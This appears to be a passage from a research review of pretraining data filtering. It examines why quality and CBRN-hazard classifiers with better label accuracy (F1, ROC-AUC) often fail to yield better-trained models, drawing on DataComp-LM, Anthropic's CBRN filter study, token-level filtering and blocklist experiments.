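The FineWeb-Edu filter by itself raised the model's school science score by almost 10 points but made it slightly worse at everyday reasoning. To find out why, Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of topics and formats in the filtered text, then selected random pages in the same proportions. The random pages gave 84% of the filter's average gain, so the filter seems to work mostly by changing what the corpus is about. The same method gave only 35% of the gain for another quality filter, DCLM-fasttext, which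 depends more on picking the right pages within each subject.

For the last column, the researchers trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures to predict which proportions would work best for MMLU and HellaSwag. The predicted mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the one for HellaSwag had more about hobbies and fashion. The researchers then used the classifier to choose the best pages within each topic and format, in effect giving each its own threshold. The HellaSwag score rose by 6.5 points and the MMLU score stayed about the same. Scores on the seven tests they hadn't optimized for also rose, by 1.6 points on average.

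The right mix may depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a more general web corpus, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. FineWeb-Edu was 5.0 points better for models with 240 million parameters and 4.4 points worse for models with 1 billion.

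## Why the classifier that best matches the labels may not be the best filter

A classifier that labels documents more accurately may not select better training text. Two studies trained models on the output of many filters, and in both, a filter's accuracy poorly predicted how good the resulting model would be. In one of them, the filter that agreed best with human labels produced a worse model than several filters that agreed less. FineWeb-Edu's developers assumed that a more accurate classifier would select better text when they picked the version of theirs with the best F1.

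### Image recognition and image filtering

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues, 2023) studied filters for captioned images. Developers collect billions of such images from the web to train image models, and many captions have little to do with their pictures. The usual filter is a CLIP model, a type that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Developers discard pairs that score below a threshold. The same model can recognize objects by finding which of several captions best fits a picture.

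The researchers found no correlation between how accurately CLIP models recognized objects and how well they filtered image-caption pairs. They took CLIP models trained on different data, used each one to filter the same pool of 128 million web pairs, and trained a new model on each result. They then measured the accuracy of both the filters and the new models on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. One filter was about 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, but filtered just as well.

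The filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean public collection, and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered web pairs. They trained a filter on each mixture. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell only gradually as the unfiltered share rose, but even a small share made their filtering much worse. From that point on, the data they selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data.

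A plausible explanation is that the two jobs need different things from the training data. A model can learn what a dog looks like from the good captions even if other captions are nonsense. But a filter has to give nonsense a low score, and a model trained on mismatched pairs has learned to treat some of them as matches. Clean data can also make up for having less of it. A filter trained on about 30 million pairs from three public collections did slightly better than OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million. Models trained on the smaller filter's output scored 30.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for those trained on the output of OpenAI's. In a larger version of the experiment, the scores were 59.1% and 57.8%.

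This is only indirect evidence about document-level scores, because ImageNet measures how well a model names objects, not how often it judges a caption correctly. Improving a filter in ordinary ways also helped. Fine-tuning one on carefully captioned images and on ImageNet itself raised the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected from 62.4% to 67.8%. Much of that gain probably came from tuning the filter toward ImageNet, since the average over 38 tests rose only from 55.0% to 56.0%.

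### Filters that agree with people

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, made a more direct comparison, using text and human labels. They built a test bed in which researchers filter the same pool of web pages and train models with a fixed recipe, so only the training data differs. Their main measure, CORE, is the average accuracy on 22 tests, each rescaled so that random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%.

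The best filters used fastText, a fast and simple classifier that scores a page by its words and short phrases. The reference set made a large difference. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, CORE was 34.7% with a reference set of web pages linked from Reddit, 35.7% with Wikipedia and 41.0% with the best set. The best set combined synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

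To test whether human judgment could identify good filters, the researchers asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labelled each page, and the majority decided. The researchers then measured how well each filter's scores separated the good pages from the bad ones. For each filter, they also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the 15% of pages that the filter scored highest.

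The best and worst fastText filters had about the same ROC-AUC on the human labels, around 73%. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a page is helpful, reached about 82%. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5% on CORE, while several fastText filters produced models that scored over 31%. Most individual tests also showed no relationship between a filter's ROC-AUC and the model's score. Filters that agreed more with people may have produced models that scored slightly higher on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, but they produced models that scored slightly lower on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. In both cases ROC-AUC explained less than 30% of the variation between models.

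This evidence is limited. With 499 pages, each ROC-AUC has a margin of error of roughly five points if the labels split fairly evenly, so the study could easily have missed small differences between the fastText filters. AskLLM's nine-point lead is probably real, but it is only one filter. Agreement with people still had some value, since AskLLM scored 28.6% in the main comparison of filters, compared with 27.5% for pages that no quality classifier had filtered. The researchers say they couldn't do enough repeated training runs to measure chance variation properly.

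The labels are also unreliable. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 71% of pages, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Annotators had instructions to judge how useful a page would be for training, with a link to a list of the tests used to evaluate the models, so the labels aren't purely a matter of taste. But annotators can't tell how much a model will learn from a page by reading it, so their labels are educated guesses. They also had to look out for vulgar language and personal information, which could make a page unsuitable without making it any less useful for CORE.

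Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text with too little variety. Their instructions to annotators include a recipe for five-spice noodles as an example of good text. An annotator who approves of it doesn't know whether the filter will keep ten similar recipes or ten million, though a model would learn much less from another recipe in the second case. Any filter that scores pages one at a time has this problem, so reasonable labels for individual pages can still lead to a poor collection.

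Label errors can still do harm. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied filters that remove individual tokens and filters that remove whole documents, simulated worse classifiers by randomly flipping labels. It found that filtering was highly sensitive to these errors, although bad classifiers could still be turned into good filters. This fits the damage from unfiltered pairs in the image experiment. It is therefore reasonable to expect cleaner labels to improve a given filter, but much less safe to compare two different kinds of filter by how well they match one set of labels.

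### What the ideal classifier measures

Most quality filters use only a reference set and a sample of ordinary web text, with no human labels. In a study at Apple, Nait Saada and colleagues worked out what a perfect classifier would compute if it were trained to tell the two apart. They wanted to explain why strict filtering can make a model worse at predicting the reference set.

Write pHQ(x) for how common a document x is in the reference set, and pLQ(x) for how common it is on the ordinary web. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, so before it reads a document, the chance that it came from the reference set is one half. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after reading it:

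s(x) = ½pHQ(x) / (½pHQ(x) + ½pLQ(x)) = pHQ(x) / (pHQ(x) + pLQ(x))

No classifier can tell the two sources apart more accurately than one that uses this score. Dividing the top and bottom by pLQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = pHQ(x) / pLQ(x)

So the ranking depends only on the ratio r. A document can get a high score because it is common in the reference set, rare on the web, or both. Here is an invented example with two kinds of document.

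| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference set, pHQ | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Share of the web, pLQ | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 1 | 10 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Kind A is twice as common in the reference set as kind B, but it gets a much lower score because it is also common on the web. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.8, which keeps only text that is at least four times as common in the reference set as on the web, and that 5% of the web passes. The filter then removes all of kind A and raises kind B from 0.1% of the text to 2%, twice its share of the reference set. The filtered corpus therefore has a different mix from the reference set, even though no classifier with the same information could predict the labels better.

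A more accurate classifier may not be a better filter. As accuracy improves, the classifier's score gets closer to s(x), but s(x) doesn't measure what a model would learn from the document. Filtering by s(x) is useful only to the extent that text that is unusually common in the reference set is also good training text.

Real classifiers can find easier ways to tell the sources apart. One reference set in the Apple study, OpenOrca, contains questions and answers written partly by language models. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages high scores. The researchers tried to fix this by changing which lengths of OpenOrca document they trained it on, but the bias disappeared only when they matched the lengths of the web pages instead. A held-out test set from the same two sources would have the same difference in length, so the shortcut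 would raise the classifier's document-level accuracy even though a page's length is very little evidence of its quality.

### Why predictions of the reference set get worse

In the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, loss on most of the reference sets followed a U-shaped curve as filtering got stricter, even while accuracy on school science questions generally rose. If a model has learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set has two parts:

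loss = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered text)

H is the loss that even a perfect model of the reference set would have, and filtering can't change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from learning a different mix of text, and it is zero only if the two mixes are the same. Rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering was moving the training text away from the reference set, as with kind A in the example.

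To test this, the researchers sorted the documents in one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by score. As filtering got stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the top-scoring group, but their loss on the lowest-scoring group, which most resembles ordinary web text, rose sharply. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gives the U-shaped curve. This is quite convincing, because the damage appears in exactly the documents where the formula predicts it.

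It also suggests why the benchmark scores kept improving. The top-scoring documents were more like the science questions than the rest of KnowledgePile was. When the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on only the top tenth of KnowledgePile, it got better at the science questions, but fine-tuning on the whole set for the same number of tokens didn't help. The web-like part of a reference set may be its weakest part, and the classifier in effect filters the reference set as well as the web.

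The researchers also tried to match the reference set's mix directly, by dividing the web into thousands of clusters of similar text and sampling from each in proportion to its share of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but they did worse on the benchmark. When the benchmark itself was the reference set, copying its mix gave better results on both measures. So a close match helps only if the developer wants a model that is good at the reference text.

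These are small models, and most of the evidence comes from one set of science questions. The best reference set also varied by benchmark, so the results don't show that the unusual part of every reference set is the valuable part.

### Good examples as training text

The text that defines quality for a classifier isn't always the best text to train on. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by making a reference set large enough to train on. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of web pages and treated those pages as a new reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of web pages, chosen by a classifier that used the set as its reference, reached 53.8%. The second selection was also much stricter, which may explain some of the gain.

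The other two studies support the same conclusion. Fang and colleagues had 357 million images with human-checked captions. They used these images to train a filter, and a model trained on the filtered data scored 81.4% on ImageNet. Adding the captioned images to the filtered data as well gave 81.3%.

Li and colleagues added sources that developers usually consider high quality, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code, to several web corpora. The table shows CORE scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models when these sources made up a third of the training text.

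| Web corpus | Web text only | With the added sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7% | 25.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1% | 26.5% |
| Best fastText filter | 31.1% | 29.9% |

The added sources improved the weaker corpora and made the best one worse. CORE mostly measures language understanding, so this result doesn't show that code and papers are bad training text in general. A developer who wanted a programming assistant would keep the code.

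Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's score behaves like a measure of quality. They reasoned that if one body of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should sometimes be better at predicting even the dirty text, because it learns faster. This mostly held when they made dirty text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they divided web pages into bands by classifier score. Models trained on some middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. The researchers think the middle bands may be more varied, and Longpre and colleagues suspected something similar about medium-quality text.

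### Whether ranking is a better test than accuracy

A developer could reply that these results show only that people use the wrong document-level score. A classifier used for filtering needs to rank better pages above worse ones, but it doesn't need to give each page the right grade. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) make this argument about filters for 35 European languages in *Judging Quality Across Languages*.

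Three people graded each of 511 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The graders attended a training session because some had misunderstood the task in a pilot, even with written guidelines. The researchers then had several language models grade the same pages and compared the results using F1 and Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the pages.

Google's Gemma 3 was among the worst models by F1 and the best by Spearman correlation, because it often graded pages about one grade too high. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5 to pages that deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets every grade wrong but still ranks the pages perfectly. The extra grade makes no difference if the developer keeps the top 30% of pages, but with a fixed threshold of 3, the filter would also keep every page that deserved a 2.

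Ali and colleagues tested whether Gemma's low F1 mattered for training. They trained small, fast classifiers to imitate the grades from Gemma and from Meta's Llama 3.3, which had a better F1, and used each classifier to select the top 30% of Spanish web pages. 2-billion-parameter models trained on the two selections performed about equally well. Results were better when they kept only the pages that classifiers based on three different language models all placed in their top 30%, though this rule was also stricter.

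This is good evidence that a low F1 can be misleading, and F1 is also the measure on which Anthropic's unsuccessful CBRN filter looked best. But the experiment covers only one language and two classifiers, both of which rank pages well. To show that a better ranking produces a better model, the researchers would also have needed to train a model on pages selected by a classifier that ranks pages badly.

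In *DataComp-LM*, how well a classifier ranked pages against the human labels also failed to predict which filter would produce the best model. AskLLM had the highest ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, but produced a worse model than several fastText filters. The two studies are compatible if educational value is a better basis for ranking pages than the annotators' guesses about usefulness, or if the classifiers based on Gemma and Llama performed alike only because they chose similar pages.

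Another problem with measures such as ROC-AUC and Spearman correlation is that they depend on the order of all the pages, while a strict filter uses only the top of the list. If 30 of 100 pages are good and the filter keeps 10, a classifier can score poorly on these measures because it ranks 20 of the good pages last, even though all 10 pages the filter keeps are good.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
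|---|---|---|
| Top 10 pages | 10 bad | 10 good |
| Other 90 pages | 30 good, followed by 60 bad | 20 good and 70 bad, in random order |
| ROC-AUC | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Good pages kept | 0 | 10 |

The first classifier has a much better ROC-AUC but selects nothing useful. Real classifiers are rarely this extreme, but a milder version of the problem could easily occur if a spam page scores very highly because it imitates the reference set. Precision among the pages the filter would keep is a better check, though it still depends on how accurate the labels are.

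### Testing a filter by training on its output

Training a model on each filter's output requires no labels, and using small models can reduce the compute needed. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes and measured how well the results at each size correlated with those for 6.9-billion-parameter models.

| Model size | H100-hours per run | Correlation with the largest models |
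|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 3,700 | – |

A run of about a day on a single chip is therefore a fairly good guide, at least for average performance and models up to this size. Results on a single kind of question may be less stable. For example, FineWeb-Edu's advantage on sentence inference reversed in larger models.

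*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models for phones and similar devices, describes a way to test filters with less computation. Its developers started with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. To test a filter, they trained the model on another 10 billion tokens, with 30% of the text selected by the filter and 70% from the usual mixture. They then compared the result with the same model after training on the usual mixture alone. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens.

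The saving depends on having a suitable model to start from. Most companies that build language models will already have one. Training one on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 13,000 GPU-hours at the same rate, so a developer without one would need to run about 12 tests before the method saved any computation.

The developers first used the test on possible reference texts and kept those that improved the model. They then trained a classifier on these texts, used the same test on its selections, adjusted the reference set and repeated the process. The first step relies on the assumption, stated in *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), that good training text will also help a classifier identify other useful text. The Apple results are a reason to doubt that this always holds. Testing the classifier's selections too is sensible because it can catch cases where the assumption fails.

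Finally, the developers trained new models of about 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each from unfiltered FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and the new filter's selection. The models' average scores on nine English tests were 42.3%, 44.6% and 45.9%, respectively. The new filter also avoided most of the losses on everyday reasoning that come with FineWeb-Edu. On CommonSenseQA, the scores were 34.3%, 31.5% and 36.5%, in the same order.

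Short tests at the end of training can mislead because text near the end can affect a model more than the same text would earlier, as Lu and colleagues found with safety data. A filter that looks good over the last 10 billion tokens could also be too narrow to supply a whole corpus. The final runs on 100 billion tokens help guard against this. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* uses runs of similar length, 103 billion tokens, to compare its filters.

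Judging a filter by training a model on its output can also mislead if the filter selects text containing the test questions. Web crawls contain copies of many public benchmarks, and a model that has seen the answers will do well whether or not the rest of its training text is good. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, compares how four quality classifiers score leaked benchmark questions and argues that the best fastText filter from *DataComp-LM* would increase these questions' share of the training data. This is plausible because that filter's reference set consists largely of questions and answers.

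Li and colleagues checked for leaked questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They removed training text that matched the benchmarks' questions and answers, then retrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the filter's success on those tests. A different filter or a newer web crawl could leave far more leaked questions in the training data, so a developer would need to repeat the check for each one.

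## Weapons filters whose test scores did not predict the trained model

The same mismatch appeared in a filter for weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues built CBRN classifiers at Anthropic, and the only filter that failed to lower a model's score on weapons questions used the classifier with the best F1. That classifier was a large language model following written instructions, like the one that best matched the labels in *DataComp-LM*.

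### Six classifiers and a synthetic test

The researchers tried six ways of finding harmful documents:

- **Fine-tuned classifier.** They trained a small language model on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier.** They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written definition of harmful CBRN content and asked it to flag documents that fit. They tried two versions of the definition.
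- **Loss comparison (two methods).** They made one model a specialist in CBRN text, either by fine-tuning it or by putting harmful documents in its prompt. If the specialist predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, they labelled the document harmful.
- **fastText.** They trained a version of the cheap word-based classifier used in *DataComp-LM*.
- **Name matching.** They counted how densely a document mentioned names from a list of sensitive CBRN terms.

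The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they had language models write them. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests, and the harmless ones were the ordinary version's answers to biology and chemistry questions from MMLU. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on this test, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers didn't score name matching because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

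A gap of 0.02 is small. On 1,000 documents, half of them harmful, it would mean roughly 40 mistakes versus 60, which is barely enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The study doesn't report the size of its test set.

The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't measure how much harmful text a classifier missed.

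### Three filters and the models they produced

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier instead. They built three filters around that classifier: one used it alone, one also flagged documents by name matching, and one added the prompted classifier as a second step. For each comparison, they trained two models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and they repeated this at several thresholds.

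The fine-tuned classifier worked without name matching. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance. Adding name matching didn't consistently improve the result, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the harmful documents that contained those names.

Adding the prompted classifier made the filter ineffective, and the resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. A developer choosing a filter by F1 score would probably have picked this one, since it combined the two best classifiers.

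The researchers also tested the models on harmless tasks. With the fine-tuned classifier alone, filtering didn't seem to hurt performance on prose, code, MMLU as a whole or its biology and chemistry questions. Mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. At the threshold of 0.939, performance didn't drop significantly on any of the harmless tasks.

### Why the second step may have failed

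Chen and colleagues mainly suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. The two tests covered the same topics, since the harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions and the researchers also used WMDP to test the trained models, so subject matter can't be the main difference. A model's answer to an exam question is usually tidy and sticks to one subject, while a web page might be a scanned thesis with one dangerous paragraph, or a forum thread that drifts from gardening to pesticides.

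The test also left out most of the hard cases. Its harmless documents were answers to ordinary science questions, so a classifier could score very well just by distinguishing texts about cell division from texts about dangerous pathogens. The corpus presumably also contained news reports on chemical attacks, histories of arms control and papers on vaccine design. A classifier has to identify which of these would help someone build a weapon, and an F1 of 0.96 on the synthetic test is very weak evidence that it can. The score may also have depended on who wrote the test documents, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in effect grading its own text.

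Anthropic had a similar experience with a classifier that flags conversations about nuclear weapons. In deployment, conversations often fell into gray areas that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data. Some flagged exchanges were harmless discussions of current events, which became clear only when a second system reviewed several conversations together.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Anthropic usually trains its fine-tuned classifiers on synthetic examples too, so the move to real web text should have been difficult for both classifiers. Chen and colleagues therefore add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt. Whoever writes the prompt has to anticipate the borderline cases, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn unstated distinctions from examples. They didn't test this directly, but it could be tested by having experts label a few hundred real documents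 from the corpus and scoring both classifiers on them.

A simpler possibility is that the second step changed how much text the filter removed. The researchers scored the prompted classifier alone but trained models only on its combination with the fine-tuned one. Because it takes more compute, the prompted classifier presumably checked only documents that the fine-tuned one had flagged, and the filter kept any that it cleared. In an invented example, the corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, and the prompted classifier flags 96% of the hazardous documents it checks and 4% of the harmless ones.

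| | Fine-tuned classifier alone | With the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 900 | 864 |
| Harmless documents removed | 600 | 24 |
| Precision | 60% | 97% |
| Recall | 90% | 86% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The second step makes the filter much more accurate, but it also returns 576 harmless documents to the training data. These documents are probably close in subject to the hazardous ones, since the fine-tuned classifier mistook them for hazardous. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, and ordinary papers on virology or toxicology may contain many of its answers. A filter that correctly keeps those papers could therefore reduce the model's WMDP score less than one that wrongly removes them.

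The manual review counts against this explanation. If nearly everything the fine-tuned classifier flagged was harmful, there were few false alarms to correct, and the second step probably cleared mostly harmful documents. The study doesn't report how much text each filter removed, so it's hard to choose between the two explanations. Neither explains why the WMDP score went up. But if the second step returned most of the flagged text, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on nearly the same data, and small random differences could have given either one the higher score.

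### How much weight the numbers can bear

WMDP has 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry. If the researchers used all of them, a drop of 2.9 points is about 49 questions. Guessing would get about 420 right, the unfiltered model got about 566 and the filtered model got about 518. Any difference between filters therefore had to appear within the gap of about 146 questions between the unfiltered model and guessing.

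Chen and colleagues give a margin of error of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If the two errors are independent, the drop is 2.9 ± 0.6 points, and the relative reduction is 33%, plus or minus five or six percentage points. So the fine-tuned filter very probably did reduce the model's knowledge. The size of the reduction is less certain, partly because 33% is the result at one of several thresholds, and the study doesn't report results on a separate set of questions to confirm it.

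The evidence that the two-step filter failed is weaker. The study describes pairs of models, so each point on its graphs probably comes from very few training runs, and WMDP performance increased only slightly. It is safer to conclude that this filter had no visible benefit than that prompted classifiers make models more dangerous. Because the filter's components had the two best F1 scores, this is still a serious failure for the synthetic test, which was supposed to help the researchers choose a filter.

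The low starting score also affects the tests of harmless knowledge, because a model that gets 33.7% on WMDP may also be weak at college chemistry and so have had little benign science to lose. All the main results come from a model size the researchers call medium, and they don't say whether larger models would show the same pattern.

### A comparison in which better classifiers made better filters

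*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests whether better classifiers make better filters, and mostly finds that they do. Its models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They built six classifiers that label individual tokens as medical or not.

| Language model behind the classifier | F1 on web text |
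|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| New model with 65 million parameters, trained on educational web pages | 0.834 |
| Pair of 61-million-parameter models, reading forward and backward | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with extra medical text in training | 0.877 |
| Pair of 113-million-parameter models | 0.885 |
| Pair of 224-million-parameter models | 0.894 |

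The researchers filtered the corpus with each classifier and trained a series of models, up to 521 million parameters, on each result. Classifiers that labelled tokens more accurately generally produced models that were worse at predicting medical text for a given level of performance on other text. Similarly, in a second experiment, classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were slightly less accurate than those trained on token labels and made slightly worse filters.

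The design of this comparison may explain why its result differed from Anthropic's. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, so no filter removed more text than another. They scored the classifiers on pages from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus they were about to filter, instead of on synthetic answers. All six classifiers applied the same simple method to different language models and were trained on the same labels. Under those conditions, it seems reasonable to use F1 to choose between classifiers. Chen and colleagues compared very different kinds of classifier on artificial text and then combined two of them, so their F1 scores were much less likely to be informative.

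In the same study, the best document classifier had a higher F1 than the best token classifier (0.941 compared with 0.894), but filtering whole documents was much less effective than removing individual tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on document-filtered text predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model would with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the figure was less than one seven-thousandth.

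These F1 scores measure different things, so they should not be compared directly. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Just 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Even a perfectly accurate document classifier would therefore remove a lot of harmless text and miss many medical passages. The same could happen with weapons knowledge if the dangerous details are scattered through long papers that are mostly about something else.

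Medical text is convenient for this research because it is so common. Hazardous weapons text is probably far rarer than one token in five, which makes false alarms harder to control and leaves researchers fewer real examples for testing a classifier. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using realistic test sets than for trusting F1 for a CBRN filter.

Few other studies compare hazard filters by the models they produce, though O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data filtered in several ways. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that the effect of filtering may be sensitive to details of implementation. But model cards often omit basic facts such as how much data a developer removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers may discover a bad filter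 only at the end of a long training run, when they might have to start again.

### The cost to nearby science

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in biology and chemistry. The fine-tuned filter avoided a significant loss at its chosen threshold, but multiple-choice accuracy is a fairly coarse measure because a model can become less sure of an answer and still pick it.

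Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a finer measure, task loss, while testing a method for suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. Task loss is how badly a model predicts the text of the correct answer to a question. Their comparison included ordinary document and token filters for medical text. The table shows how much task loss increased relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. A large increase is the aim for medicine but is unwanted for biology.

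| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Either filter damaged biology about a quarter to a third as much as medicine. Both did far less damage to general knowledge. Task loss on MMLU's other science subjects and its non-science subjects rose by at most 0.03 with the document filter and 0.16 with the token filter. So a developer who checks only general ability could easily miss most of the damage.

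The token filter removed about twice as much medical knowledge as the document filter, but it also removed about twice as much biology. This is consistent with the finding that token filtering offers a better trade-off, because a document filter strict enough to remove as much medical knowledge might have removed even more biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and didn't vary classifier quality. They note that the same classifier sorted the web text used in some of their tests, so those tests may share its errors. The biology questions come from MMLU and don't have that problem.

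Some of the damage comes from how "medical" was defined. In the token-filtering study, whose approach Glarou and Jaggi followed, the term includes virology, immunology and human physiology, which all overlap heavily with biology. A CBRN filter has a narrower target and may do less damage.

A narrower target may also make the filter less effective. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that removing an entire field of science or engineering can create a durable safeguard, while removing a niche scientific topic does not. The developer then has to decide how much neighboring science to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests two filters on Wikipedia: a weak one that removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The researchers compared these with a method that kept all the articles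 but confined what the model learned about biology to a set of parameters that they could delete afterward. For the same loss of nearby knowledge, this method removed more biology than either filter.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering with nearly perfect labels in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They separated virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from general text largely by each paper's archive or subject category, so they didn't need a classifier. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered models fell further behind on the removed subjects as size increased, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. Filtering was much less effective when only some of the hazardous text was labeled.

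They report results as a compute ratio, which is the share of an unfiltered model's training after which it had reached the same loss. Small improvements in loss take a lot of computation, so this measure can reveal costs that look trivial on other scales. Chen and colleagues' score for prose and code, for example, is

2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

A 2% rise in perplexity still gives a near-perfect score of 0.98, but reversing it could take considerably more than 2% extra training.

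Even perfect labels don't guarantee a clean separation between dangerous and general knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the modular pretraining work, says some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to remove them cleanly. A model can also learn a lot about a topic indirectly. In a small experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed every story in the category about deadlines and time limits, and the resulting model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training.

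## How much document-level error a weapons filter can make before the model shows it

The published experiments suggest that a filter can work despite many false alarms (harmless documents removed), but that even a low rate of misses (hazardous documents kept) can undo much of its effect. The best evidence on false alarms comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose simplest filter was probably wrong about most of the web pages it removed but still eliminated about two thirds of the proxy knowledge that their tests could detect.

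### A blocklist with a classifier behind it

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, the researchers started with 15,231 papers that the creators of WMDP had selected as containing proxy knowledge about biological threats. They had the language model Llama 3.3 extract technical terms from each paper and check whether each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in general biology papers. The list still contains ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as "firefly luciferase" and "memory B cells".

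The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of its terms. In the main pretraining corpus of 410 million documents, it flagged 8.42%, or about 34.5 million.

The simplest version of the filter removes every document the blocklist flags. The two-stage version passes the flagged documents to a classifier and keeps those it clears. The researchers trained the classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT, on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in pieces, and the filter removes a document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more scientific text. The classifier cleared nearly half of these, so the two-stage filter removed 4.96%.

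O'Brien and colleagues report precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier. They tested the blocklist on two versions of a test set. The first contains scientific papers and a language model's rewrites of them as articles, lectures and exams. The second adds web pages that Llama labelled. The table includes error counts calculated from the published rates and the size of each test set.

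| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| Hazardous documents missed | about 194 | about 194 |
| Harmless documents flagged | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |

Adding the web pages produced no new misses and about 6,640 new false alarms, one for each harmless page added. The researchers took those pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any hazardous ones, and every harmless one counted as a false alarm. The 98.2% recall therefore applies only to scientific papers and their rewrites, and doesn't measure how much hazardous text the blocklist misses on ordinary web pages.

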